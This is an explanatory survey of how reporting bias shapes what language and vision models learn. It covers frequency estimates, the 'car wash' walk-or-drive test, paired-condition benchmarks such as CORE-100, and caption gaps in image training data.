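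Word associations probably explain much of the difference, since most of the impossible events had an object acting like a person, such as a laptop buying a teacher. Nannies and boys can both tutor and be tutored, so the words fit in either order, and a model must have learned who usually teaches whom. Kauf and colleagues also tested four simpler programs, most of which relied on associations between words. These got between 66% and 90% of the impossible events right, but three of the four did no better than chance on the unlikely ones. Even so, the difference between living and lifeless things did not fully explain the models' results.

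The perfect human score is partly a product of the method, because Kauf and colleagues excluded participants who didn't rate the possible events clearly above the impossible ones. The 95% score is more informative. People found the unlikely events somewhat harder, and they rated the two sentences in those pairs much closer together.

Larger models did better on the unlikely events, and the largest, with 30 billion parameters, scored highest at 84%. GPT-3 is nearly six times that size, and accuracy on colours was still rising at the largest sizes of both GPT-3 and PaLM, so even larger models may well have closed more of the gap.

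### Groups that writers seldom name

Writers also leave out what they expect readers to assume about a person. Linguists call the option that needs no label "unmarked". In much English-language writing, "CEO" alone suggests a man, and writers are more likely to specify "female CEO" than "male CEO". Counting labels therefore underestimates whichever group writers treat as the default, for the same reason that counting birthplaces made most Canadians look like immigrants.

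The habit can also spoil tests for prejudice. A common test inserts the names of different groups into the same sentence and checks whether the model's output changes. In *Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained models from three families to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, then ran this test on them. One set of sentences gave plain definitions of jobs, such as cartoonist, with an ethnic group added before the job. The label should always have been neutral.

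Kohankhaki and colleagues found that, across their tests, models tended to mistake sentences about white people for negative ones more often than the average for all groups. They think this is more likely to be because phrases like "white cartoonist" are unusual than because the models are prejudiced against white people. Much of the training text comes from places where most people are white and writers rarely mention that someone is white.

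They did not test that explanation directly, and it doesn't account for everything they found. Some of the models made similar errors about African Americans, a group that writers do tend to name. Another possibility is that people who write "white" are often writing about racial conflict, so the word appears in unhappy passages and the models have learned that association quite accurately. In either case, the result is weak evidence of how a model treats someone whose ethnicity the text doesn't state. Names or home towns would test that better, because ordinary writing often uses them to convey a person's background.

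A model's figures about groups don't simply reflect how often writers mention them. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compared real rates of disease with GPT-4's estimates and with how often online text mentions a racial group within 100 words of a disease. Tuberculosis is relatively common among Asian Americans, and GPT-4's estimate was fairly high even though the text seldom mentioned the two together. For hepatitis B, the text slightly overstated the share of Asian people, and GPT-4 overstated it considerably.

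GPT-4o also exaggerated real political differences when it simulated voters in the 2020 American election for *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024). It got the direction of the differences between demographic groups right but made them larger than they were in a Pew Research Center survey. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes a related problem in earlier research, where models' simulated survey answers came close to a population's average but missed much of the range of opinion within it.

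Reporting bias could cause both errors, since people write more about young voters leaning left than about the many who don't. But post-training could also narrow the range of a model's answers, and these comparisons don't separate the two causes.

### Asking for the number

Researchers can now ask a language model how common something is. People often answer such questions badly. They tend to judge by how easily examples come to mind, and *CogBias* (2026) cites 1982 research in which people overestimated the frequency of memorable dangers such as plane crashes and homicides. According to *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (2026), people in Europe and the United States substantially overestimate the size of racial and immigrant minorities, and members of minorities often overestimate the size of their own group. Fiction also provides skewed examples. *Hollywood's misrepresentation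 of death* (2024) found that films strongly overrepresent suicide, and to a lesser degree accidents, compared with the leading causes of death in the United States in 2021. A language model learns from news and film scripts, and also from people's mistaken beliefs.

There seems to be no published test of whether recent models make the same mistakes about causes of death. Our World in Data's comparison of deaths and news coverage would be a good starting point, because researchers could use it to check whether a model's overestimates grow with the coverage. But official tables of deaths are easy to find online, so a model could pass by remembering one. A test on causes of minor injury at home might reveal more.

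The closest thing to a direct comparison between models and people concerns global development. In 2017, Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that promotes the use of statistics, asked people twelve three-choice questions. It reported that only 10% of people beat chance and that 15% got every question wrong. Someone guessing at random would get all twelve wrong less than 1% of the time, so a lot of people must have held false beliefs rather than simply not known the answers.

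Gapminder's *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes a similar test for chatbots, with 365 questions, each asked in up to 108 wordings. In early 2025 the chatbots far outperformed people but still had some misconceptions, according to WAB's *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a teaching page from an international school in Beijing. A student project, *Analysis of Different LLMs (Large Language Models)*, found that every model seemed to be right at least half the time, that OpenAI's o3 did best, and that newer models were not always better than older ones.

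The wording of the prompt affected the answer. When asked what share of the world's waste comes from North America, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered about 14% if the prompt also asked it to explain its answer, but chose 42% if the prompt asked for text for a museum poster that would attract visitors. This is a single example, but a writer would want a surprising number on a poster.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people's and models' estimates of the chance that a man, and not a woman, was the pilot. The average was about 93% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 87% for GPT-4o and 77% for people. Women are a small minority of pilots, so here too the models' figures are probably closer to the truth. The models' answers also varied much less than people's.

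Statistics about rare things have been harder for models. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models from late 2023 21 questions, twice each, about how many Americans have or develop certain diseases. They counted answers as correct if they were within 10% of the published figure. ChatGPT-4 was right 76% of the time and ChatGPT-3.5 45%. ChatGPT-3.5 got 73% right for high blood pressure and diabetes, but only 15% for two rare diseases, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cancer of the larynx. ChatGPT-4 got 82% and 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small test.

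ChatGPT-3.5 often gave no figure, so its low score does not show that it treated rare diseases as common. When Zhu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 reference material containing the answers, its accuracy rose to 89.5%, which suggests that many of its errors came from lacking the right number.

### How rational are other people?

Models also misjudge how people behave. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, used nearly 10,000 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10 or nothing. They compared people's choices with a simple standard of rationality, taking the gamble with the higher expected value (average payoff), and found a correlation of 0.48.

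When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the standard. When it answered straight away, the correlation was 0.28. Reasoning made the predictions more accurate, raising their correlation with people's real choices from 0.48 to 0.61, but it also made people look far more rational than they are. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to human choices when the researchers asked it what monkeys would do instead of people.

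Some of this could come from asking about one person at a time. If 60% of people take the better gamble in every problem, the best guess is always that a given person will take it, so someone who knew the 60% figure would still seem to believe that everyone is rational. However, the models' answers followed expected value almost as closely when they estimated what proportion of people would choose each gamble. A more basic objection is that expected value is a debatable standard, because a person who badly needs $5 has good reason to take the certain $5.

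People make a similar mistake. Psychologists had already found that people judge what others like as though others choose rationally. In a second experiment, the models judged what somebody liked from the set of objects that person had picked, and GPT-4o's judgments had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Liu, Geng and colleagues suggest that editing contributes to the models' error, because it removes many mistakes from published text. Writers may also leave out their careless choices, or supply a reason for them afterwards. The problems themselves could play a part, since a gamble with stated odds looks like a textbook exercise with a right answer.

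### Size, post-training and step-by-step reasoning

The strongest evidence is that size helps. Larger versions of GPT-3 and PaLM were much better at typical colours, and larger models were also better at recognising unlikely events. The largest PaLM reached 81% on colours without post-training, so models can learn that kind of fact without it. It is much less clear whether post-training helps models judge frequencies, because none of these experiments compares the same model before and after it. Researchers also switched from measuring the probability of a sentence to asking a direct question, which may explain some of the apparent progress since 2020.

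Making a model larger doesn't always make it more accurate about the world and less like people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models a large set of experiments designed to reveal human biases in economic decisions. Large advanced models often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs, but on tasks about preferences, models became more like people as they became larger or more advanced. The experiments tested the models' own choices, not their predictions about other people.

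Step-by-step reasoning can help a model combine facts, but it can't supply a frequency that the model has no way to work out. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of estimate with 178 statistics on health, pay and company finance, many of them chosen by combining conditions at random. One was the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Such figures are unlikely to be written down anywhere, but a model that knows enough about related subjects could estimate them well.

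Renda and colleagues compared the models' estimates with estimates from a few randomly chosen cases, such as five patients. The reasoning model o4-mini came closer to the truth than the five-case estimate 74% of the time on health, 51% on finance and 37% on pay. Against thirty cases, its success rate fell to 38% on health and 9% on pay but stayed at 51% on finance, probably because one enormous investment can distort even a sample of thirty companies. By average error, most models were no better than five cases. The reasoning models were not clearly more accurate than most of the others, though their uncertainty estimates tended to be more realistic.

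Models' errors on such statistics don't necessarily overestimate how common newsworthy things are. But they show that a model may know little about a quantity nobody has published, even when it can recite the published ones. Even so, combining o4-mini's estimate with five real cases gave a better answer than the five cases alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

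## Why do models overlook physical conditions that nobody states?

A model can know a physical fact and still give advice that ignores it. Early tests mainly measured whether models knew such facts. For *PIQA* (2020), Bisk, Zellers and colleagues collected thousands of practical goals, each with two suggested methods, only one of which works. One goal is to put on eyeshadow without a brush, and the two methods are to use a cotton swab or a toothpick. People picked the right method about 95% of the time, and the best language model of the day about 77%. Within a few years models had closed most of that gap, and the test was no longer much use for comparing the best ones.

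For *Global PIQA* (2025), 335 contributors from 65 countries wrote physical commonsense questions by hand in 116 languages and dialects. Many of the questions were about local foods and customs. The best models did well overall, but accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in languages with less written text, on a test where guessing gets half the answers right. Missing knowledge could explain this gap, but so could poor comprehension of those languages.

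Questions like these point the model to the relevant fact, because the two methods differ in little else. People asking for advice seldom point it out. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem. A program reasoning about an action must also know what the action leaves unchanged, and nobody can list all of that for it. Many people now use the name for the broader problem of telling which of the countless unstated facts about a situation matter to a decision.

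### A car wash 50 metres away

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question that many chatbots got wrong. The user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The car has to be at the car wash, and this is an unstated condition, something that must hold for a plan to work but that the person asking did not mention.

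Four days later Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one service, published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Wunderlich asked each model the question with no other instructions and required it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven chose driving. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five chose driving every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 15 sometimes did, and 33 never did.

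Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving. The models chose driving in 106 of all 530 repeat runs, or 20%. That is a closer comparison than the five perfect scores, because each person answered only once, not ten times. Some of the people who chose walking probably considered only the distance, since they had two buttons and little reason to think hard.

Most of the models' wrong answers gave the same reasons, that the distance was short and that walking would save fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving on the first run, but only because it argued that a walk pollutes more than a short drive, since walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. It repeated this argument in the next ten runs but chose walking every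 time.

Models also make mistakes on other puzzles of this kind. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 brainteasers, including one about whether to walk or drive a rental car to the return lot. Over ten runs, the accuracy of eight models ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. But every question contains a catch, so a model could do well by habitually rejecting the obvious answer.

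### Walking two kilometres to wash the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the unstated condition affects a model's choice. They began with seven models that anyone can download and run, which let them read off the probability of each answer directly. After the question they added a label for the final answer and calculated:

> s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

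A positive s means the model favours walking, and a negative s means it favours driving. The model writes nothing before the measurement, so s records its immediate preference.

Li and colleagues repeated the car wash question at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to buy coffee. Distance should decide the answer for coffee but make no difference for the car wash. If the condition decided the car wash answer, s would stay below zero at every distance and its graph would be flat.

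In all seven models, s fell with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for coffee, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, though the car-wash scores were lower by a roughly constant amount. The condition shifted every model's scores away from walking, but in six of the seven the shift was too small to outweigh a short distance. The table gives the first distance at which each model favoured driving.

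| Model | To the car wash | To a coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | not within 100 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. If these scores are natural logarithms, the condition cut the odds of walking by a factor of about 33 but left them above 100 to 1.

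GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, so on an ordinary test it would seem to have understood the problem. But its score also fell with distance. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it only weakly preferred walking (0.9), so a shift of about 2.5 was enough to make it favour driving to the car wash at every distance. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different format, the same model chose driving in one of ten runs.

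A model's immediate preference can differ from the answer it would give after reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking 100 kilometres for coffee, but it would presumably not recommend this if it could write out its reasoning first. A constant shift in a model's scores can also be large enough to work like a rule in practice. In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheap shop that could not provide the service needed. At every price, five of the six models tested preferred the shop that could provide it, although their scores still rose and fell with the price.

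### Which conditions models miss

Li and colleagues assembled 500 prompts and tested 14 models on them to see how widely the problem occurs. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated condition rules out the choice that looks best. These conditions fall into five types.

| What must hold | Example of a plan that fails | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Something has to be at the destination | Walking to the car wash | 61.5% |
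| The method can do the job | Carrying a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Things are in a fit state to begin | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| The place offers the service | Taking a tyre to a petrol station for repair | 83.9% |
| The steps and times are right | Going to a shop that has closed | 81.7% |

Conditions about what has to be at the destination were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 was right about 61% of the time on them and Llama 4 Scout 29%. Models also did worse when the prompt more strongly suggested the wrong answer. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions that varied the strength of this suggestion, for example by putting a car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the suggestion weakened.

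Reporting bias may help explain why the first type is so much harder. People write warnings about flat tyres and closing times because others do sometimes set off with a flat tyre or arrive too late. Hardly anyone forgets to bring the car to a car wash, so people have little reason to write a warning about it. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Pairs that differ by a word or two

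A model can answer correctly when a condition holds without having taken the condition into account. It might simply prefer driving, for example. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios that each come in two versions. The condition holds in one version, and a small edit removes it in the other. One edit changes "couch" to "lamp", because a couch is far too heavy to carry and a lamp is not.

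Five people judged every version. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version, and they fixed the wording before any model saw it. They then measured what they call selectivity:

> S = p(holds) − p(removed)

Both terms are probabilities of choosing the action that the condition calls for, the first when the condition holds and the second when the edit has removed it. Suppose a model answers each version seven times, and chooses the vehicle all seven times for the couch and twice for the lamp. Its selectivity on the pair is 7/7 − 2/7, or about 0.71. A model that chose the vehicle all 14 times would get 0, although it would get full marks on a test containing only couches.

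The table shows results from July 2026. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios in which something has to be at the destination.

| Model | Right when the condition holds | Applies the condition after its removal | Selectivity | Right when something must be at the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
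| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | – |

All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed real ones, so a test containing only real conditions would overstate how well they all perform. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real condition but came fourth on selectivity, because it still applied the condition in 18% of its answers to the edited versions. Models made this mistake at similar rates for all five types of condition. They missed real conditions mostly when something had to be at the destination.

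Li and colleagues conclude that leading models have not solved the car-wash problem. That is fair for GPT-5.4, but four of the ten models were right at least 96% of the time on conditions of that type. The average was 73%, but the models differed greatly.

The score for people is probably a little too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may also be defensible. Driving home with a lamp is not absurd, and people made the same kind of choice in one in ten of their ratings of the edited versions.

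A model can repeat the mistake when it marks other models' answers. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a sample of answers to mark, along with a description of the condition each scenario was about. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited versions as wrong. When they left out the description, all its marks were right.

### Sand in a funnel

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker needs to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, given the distance, the walking speed and the cost per trip. In another, the user plans to study the day after tomorrow to raise the mark on an exam whose results came out the day before yesterday. An answer passed only if it pointed out the problem and did not go on to produce the plan or the figure.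 The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the items, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, passed 8.8%.

Those scores do not show how often models fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues had AI models write most of the requests, disguised the physical problem in those that models handled too easily, and kept only requests that had already caused a failure. No people took the test for comparison. The marking is also strict, since an answer that warns that the funnel will not hold sand but still calculates the number of trips counts as a failure. Such answers made up 44% of GLM-5.1's total, and they would at least have warned the user.

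Items with more numbers tended to have lower pass rates. Wu and colleagues suggest that the numbers prompt models to calculate. But the items are different requests, and those with many numbers may be harder in other ways.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether models knew the facts they had failed to act on. They took cases where one of four models had noticed the problem in its answer but complied anyway, and asked that model about the fact alone, without the task. Between 90% and 97% of the new answers were right. They conclude that the task's framing suppresses knowledge the models already have.

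The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the check covered only answers that had already mentioned the problem. Answers that never mentioned it were the most common kind of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1. The bare facts were also all about impossible things, so a model that called everything impossible would have scored 100%. A better check would also follow up on the answers that never mentioned the problem, and would include an equal number of things that are possible.

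### Telling the model to check first

Several researchers have tried to fix the problem with instructions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with each set of instructions, changing the distance to 100 metres.

| Added to the question | Chose driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
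| The role, and facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway | 6 of 20 |
| The role, and an order to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the facts and the four steps | 19 of 20 |

Writing down the task seems to have made the difference. In all 17 successes with the four steps alone, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there.

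The fix did not work reliably in other settings. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same short instructions, and it chose driving 100 times out of 100. Jo then put the four steps inside the much longer instructions of a product that coaches people for job interviews. The model chose driving in 0 of 20 runs with one user's profile and 6 of 20 with another's. Under the long instructions, the model was supposed to lead with specifics, and in one informal trial it opened with "Short answer: Walk" before working out that the car had to go too. Having to answer first may have cancelled the benefit of the steps. But the model also had to play a job candidate, which could have distracted it in other ways. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so the short ones may not be the reason it answered correctly.

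On a small model, the four steps did not help. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, ran the question 210 times on Qwen3-8B with various instructions. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and with the role and the four steps it recommended walking every time. Letting it reason at length beforehand helped only slightly, although nine of the ten right answers came that way. An early version of the experiment seemed to show a bigger benefit, but the length limit had cut off many replies before they reached an answer, and the extra benefit disappeared when Jo raised the limit.

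Jo also tried to read Qwen3-8B's answer from its internal activity before it appeared in the text, using a second model trained to answer questions about that activity. Just before the recommendation, the second model gave "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. It also gave "walk" in five of the six runs that ended with "drive". Perhaps walking is Qwen3-8B's default, and reasoning occasionally overturns it late. However, the samples are small, and the method is sensitive to how the question is worded. Even when the recommendation was already in the text, the second model identified it in only 2 of 16 cases with one wording and 11 of 16 with another.

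When Wu and colleagues told models to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions could do the job, GLM-5.1's pass rate on their impossible tasks rose from 26% to 57% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13% to 43%. A looser instruction to check worked better than one that demanded a verdict in a fixed format. But every task in the set was impossible, so the results cannot show whether the models also began to object to possible tasks.

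Li and colleagues could detect that side effect because they scored instructions on both versions of each pair. They tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04.

Telling a model to list the conditions can seem more helpful than it is. On the earlier set of 500 prompts, this instruction raised the share that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten runs from 66% to 75%. On the pairs, it raised the model's accuracy by less than half a point when the condition held, and made the model apply absent conditions about five points more often. Another instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model applied many more conditions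 that did not exist while remaining as accurate as before on real ones.

The test's format may partly explain the disappointing results. Models had to put their choice on the first line of the reply, so a model with no separate reasoning stage had to choose before it could list anything. Jo's interview product seems to have failed for a similar reason. The only combination that improved involved DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it replies. But GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first, and the same instruction made it slightly worse. A fairer test of these instructions would let every model reason first and would score both versions.

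### Explanations for the failures

Missing knowledge can explain very little of the car-wash failure. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. When given no other instructions, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up question is a strong hint, but it does not state that the car has to be at the car wash, so the model must already have had that knowledge.

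The results fit better with the idea that models fail to use knowledge they have, and this could happen because people rarely write down the obvious. People normally ask whether to walk or drive when they could do either, and then the distance is a good guide. Few people would seriously ask this about a car wash. A model trained on such exchanges would learn to associate short distances with walking and would rarely see a case where that rule fails. The distance experiment is consistent with this account, since the models treated the trip to the car wash much like a trip for coffee. Nobody seems to have checked whether such exchanges in the training text are really that one-sided.

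More reasoning might help a model use the fact it had left unused. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes Chris Hay, a scientist at the company, as saying that the models that fail are typically small or have reasoning switched off. The evidence for this is mixed. In Wunderlich's test, Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time, and long reasoning barely helped Qwen3-8B. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, which may have left reasoning off for some of the large models that failed.

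A cautious default explains the opposite error, in which models act on conditions that do not hold. It also casts doubt on some of their right answers, because a model that always assumes a hidden condition will be right whenever there is one. But it cannot explain why models recommend walking to the car wash. GPT-5.4 evidently makes both errors. It missed about half of the conditions that required something to be at the destination, and it applied absent conditions in 31% of its answers to the edited versions.

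The wording of the question might also contribute to the error. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, sees such puzzles as tests of whether a model can work out what a user intends, and thinks a deliberately unclear question deserves a confused answer. Grice's account of conversation partly supports this objection. A cooperative person would not normally ask whether to walk unless walking is a real option, so a listener might assume the car is already at the car wash.

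That reading does not match what the models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions said that the car was in the driveway, and the usual reasons for walking were distance and fuel, not the car's possible location. CORE-100 left out scenarios on which people disagreed, but several models still missed many of its conditions.

### Models released since the question spread

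The original question is no longer a good test. Danilevsky said that models had already learned it from the web. When Opper later had models vote on the question, one answer cited the published results of the earlier test to support driving. Learning from the web cannot explain the first successes, though, because Wunderlich's results came out four days after the original post, too soon for developers to have trained the five consistently correct models on it.

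Newer models have not always done better. DeepSeek R1, from 2025, was right on 85% of the CORE-100 answers where something had to be at the destination, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, was right on 47%. Recent updates did improve results on the impossible tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55% of them, up from 45% for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 passed 46%, up from 41% for GPT-5.4. The real improvement may be larger, because Wu and colleagues used the two newer models, but not the two older ones, to find requests that cause failures.

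Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026, and there seem to be no published results on paired scenarios for the models that have replaced them. Four models were already close to perfect in July on conditions like the one in the car wash scenario, so researchers testing the latest models should look as hard for conditions the models apply by mistake as for conditions they miss.

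## Do pictures, video and practice supply what text omits?

A photograph of a banana shows that it is yellow, even if the caption is only "breakfast". Images can fill some of the gaps that reporting bias leaves in text. But vision-language models learn to connect words with pictures largely from captions, and the people who write captions also leave out the obvious.

### What pictures added to early models

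*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT, which learned only from text, with Oscar, a model based on BERT that also learned from captioned images. Both completed sentences about ordinary objects, with wording tuned for each model. Oscar gave the most common colour for 68% of the objects and BERT for 47%. Oscar was also well ahead on materials (66% to 45%) and slightly ahead on shapes (81% to 76%).

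Part of the gain came from the captions. A version of BERT trained only on caption text matched people's colour ratings better than ordinary BERT did, though less well than Oscar. People describing a picture apparently mention colours that other writers skip. For objects with one typical colour, labels people attached to photographs gave the right colour 80% of the time, compared with 36% for Wikipedia. The colour most often linked with penguins in Wikipedia was blue, because one species is called the blue penguin.

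Even so, the colours that Oscar predicted matched those in Wikipedia more closely than they matched people's ratings. Much larger text-only models later learned the typical colours of most objects without pictures.

### Position, number, time and negation

Colour is easy to learn from pictures, because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse. "Before" is harder, since the hour before a football match looks nothing like the hour before an exam. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath and colleagues used Grice's account of conversation to predict four things that captions would leave out.

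- Position: "a cat and a dog" is more natural than "a cat left of a dog", which raises the question of whose left.
- Number: "a group of cats" takes less effort than counting six, and readers seldom care about the difference.
- Time: nobody adds that a ball in mid-air will come down.
- Negation: people don't write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat.

They then searched the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images, for words such as "under", "before", "six" and "not". They checked 100 matches for each skill by hand, because many were phrases like "jeans under $25". Only about 0.1% of the captions described a position visible in the image. This estimate is rough because the search covered four phrases for position and omitted "on", which mostly turned up in phrases like "on sale". For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions.

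The table compares these shares with scores on four multiple-choice or counting tests. People scored 100% on all four. The open version of CLIP that Kamath and colleagues used was trained on LAION. Molmo was trained on captions whose writers were told to mention numbers and positions. OpenAI has not published o1's training data.

| Skill | Share of LAION captions | Guessing | CLIP (ViT-H/14) | Molmo 7B-D | o1 |
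|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 25.0% | 26.0% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Number | 1.7% | 11.1% | 60.0% | 83.8% | 88.2% |
| Time | 0.2% | 50.0% | 59.0% | 80.5% | 97.0% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 41.3% | 64.7% |

In a collection this size, 0.1% is still about two million captions, so rarity may not be the only problem. CLIP learns by matching each image in a batch to its own caption. To match "a cat under a table", it usually needs only to detect a cat and a table, because few other captions in the batch mention both. It can ignore "under" and still match almost as well. It seems to have ignored "not" altogether. Its accuracy at choosing what an object is *not* was close to 100% minus its accuracy at recognising what the object is, which explains how it did worse than guessing.

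### More images, bigger models and other languages

Collecting more captions does not change how people write them. To test whether scale helps anyway, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of CLIP that differed in model size, number of images (from 80 million to two billion) and length of training. The error rate on ordinary object recognition falls steeply as these increase, but the error rate on position and time did not fall at all. On negation, it fell very slightly and stayed at around 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

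Kamath and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot overcome the bias. The evidence supports this well for CLIP, but all 32 models belong to one family and share a training objective that gives them little reward for learning words like "under". LLaVA-1.5, which writes answers to questions about images, scored 38% on position with 7 billion parameters and 62% with 13 billion, though its scores on the other skills barely changed.

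Speakers of other languages might mention different things, so Kamath and colleagues also tested a small CLIP model whose training data included captions translated into English. Compared with the model trained on English captions, it did worse on position, counting and time, and slightly better on negation. The biggest gap was on counting (23% against 43%), but it is hard to interpret because the counting pictures came from LAION and the English model may have trained on them. On the other three skills, both models scored near or below the guessing rate. The results give no sign that translated captions help, and only weak evidence that they do harm.

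### Asking people to mention it

Kamath and colleagues had much more success by simply asking for the information. They paid people to caption the same 100 photographs under one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing collections, and the fourth, which they wrote themselves, asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

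| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (used for Molmo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Written for the study | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The increase in mentions of time from 2 to 44 slightly exaggerates the improvement, because COCO's instructions told people not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture. However, the LLaVA and PixMo instructions did no better. Requiring at least 50 words per caption roughly doubled people's mentions of position and number, but they still included nothing about time and no negations.

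So people can easily supply this information, but they leave it out because nobody has asked for it. It is less clear how much a model gains from having it. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a large collection with their instructions, so they instead trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples. Accuracy on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4% when 39% of the examples involved counting, and to 50.7% when 7% did. These gains are small, the extra examples came from an existing set of counting questions rather than new captions, and nobody ran the same test for the other three skills.

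The commercial models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones are good at reading positions. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict outcomes from pairs of nearly identical pictures, such as a box just short of the tipping point at a table's edge and the same box just past it. Gemini 4 Argon got both pictures right in 87% of the realistic pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Models can also use the order of events. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56% on questions about short physics videos when it received the frames in order and 44% when they were shuffled. Neither test covers negation, which was o1's weakest skill. Counting accuracy depends heavily on what is in the picture.

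### Dogs with five legs

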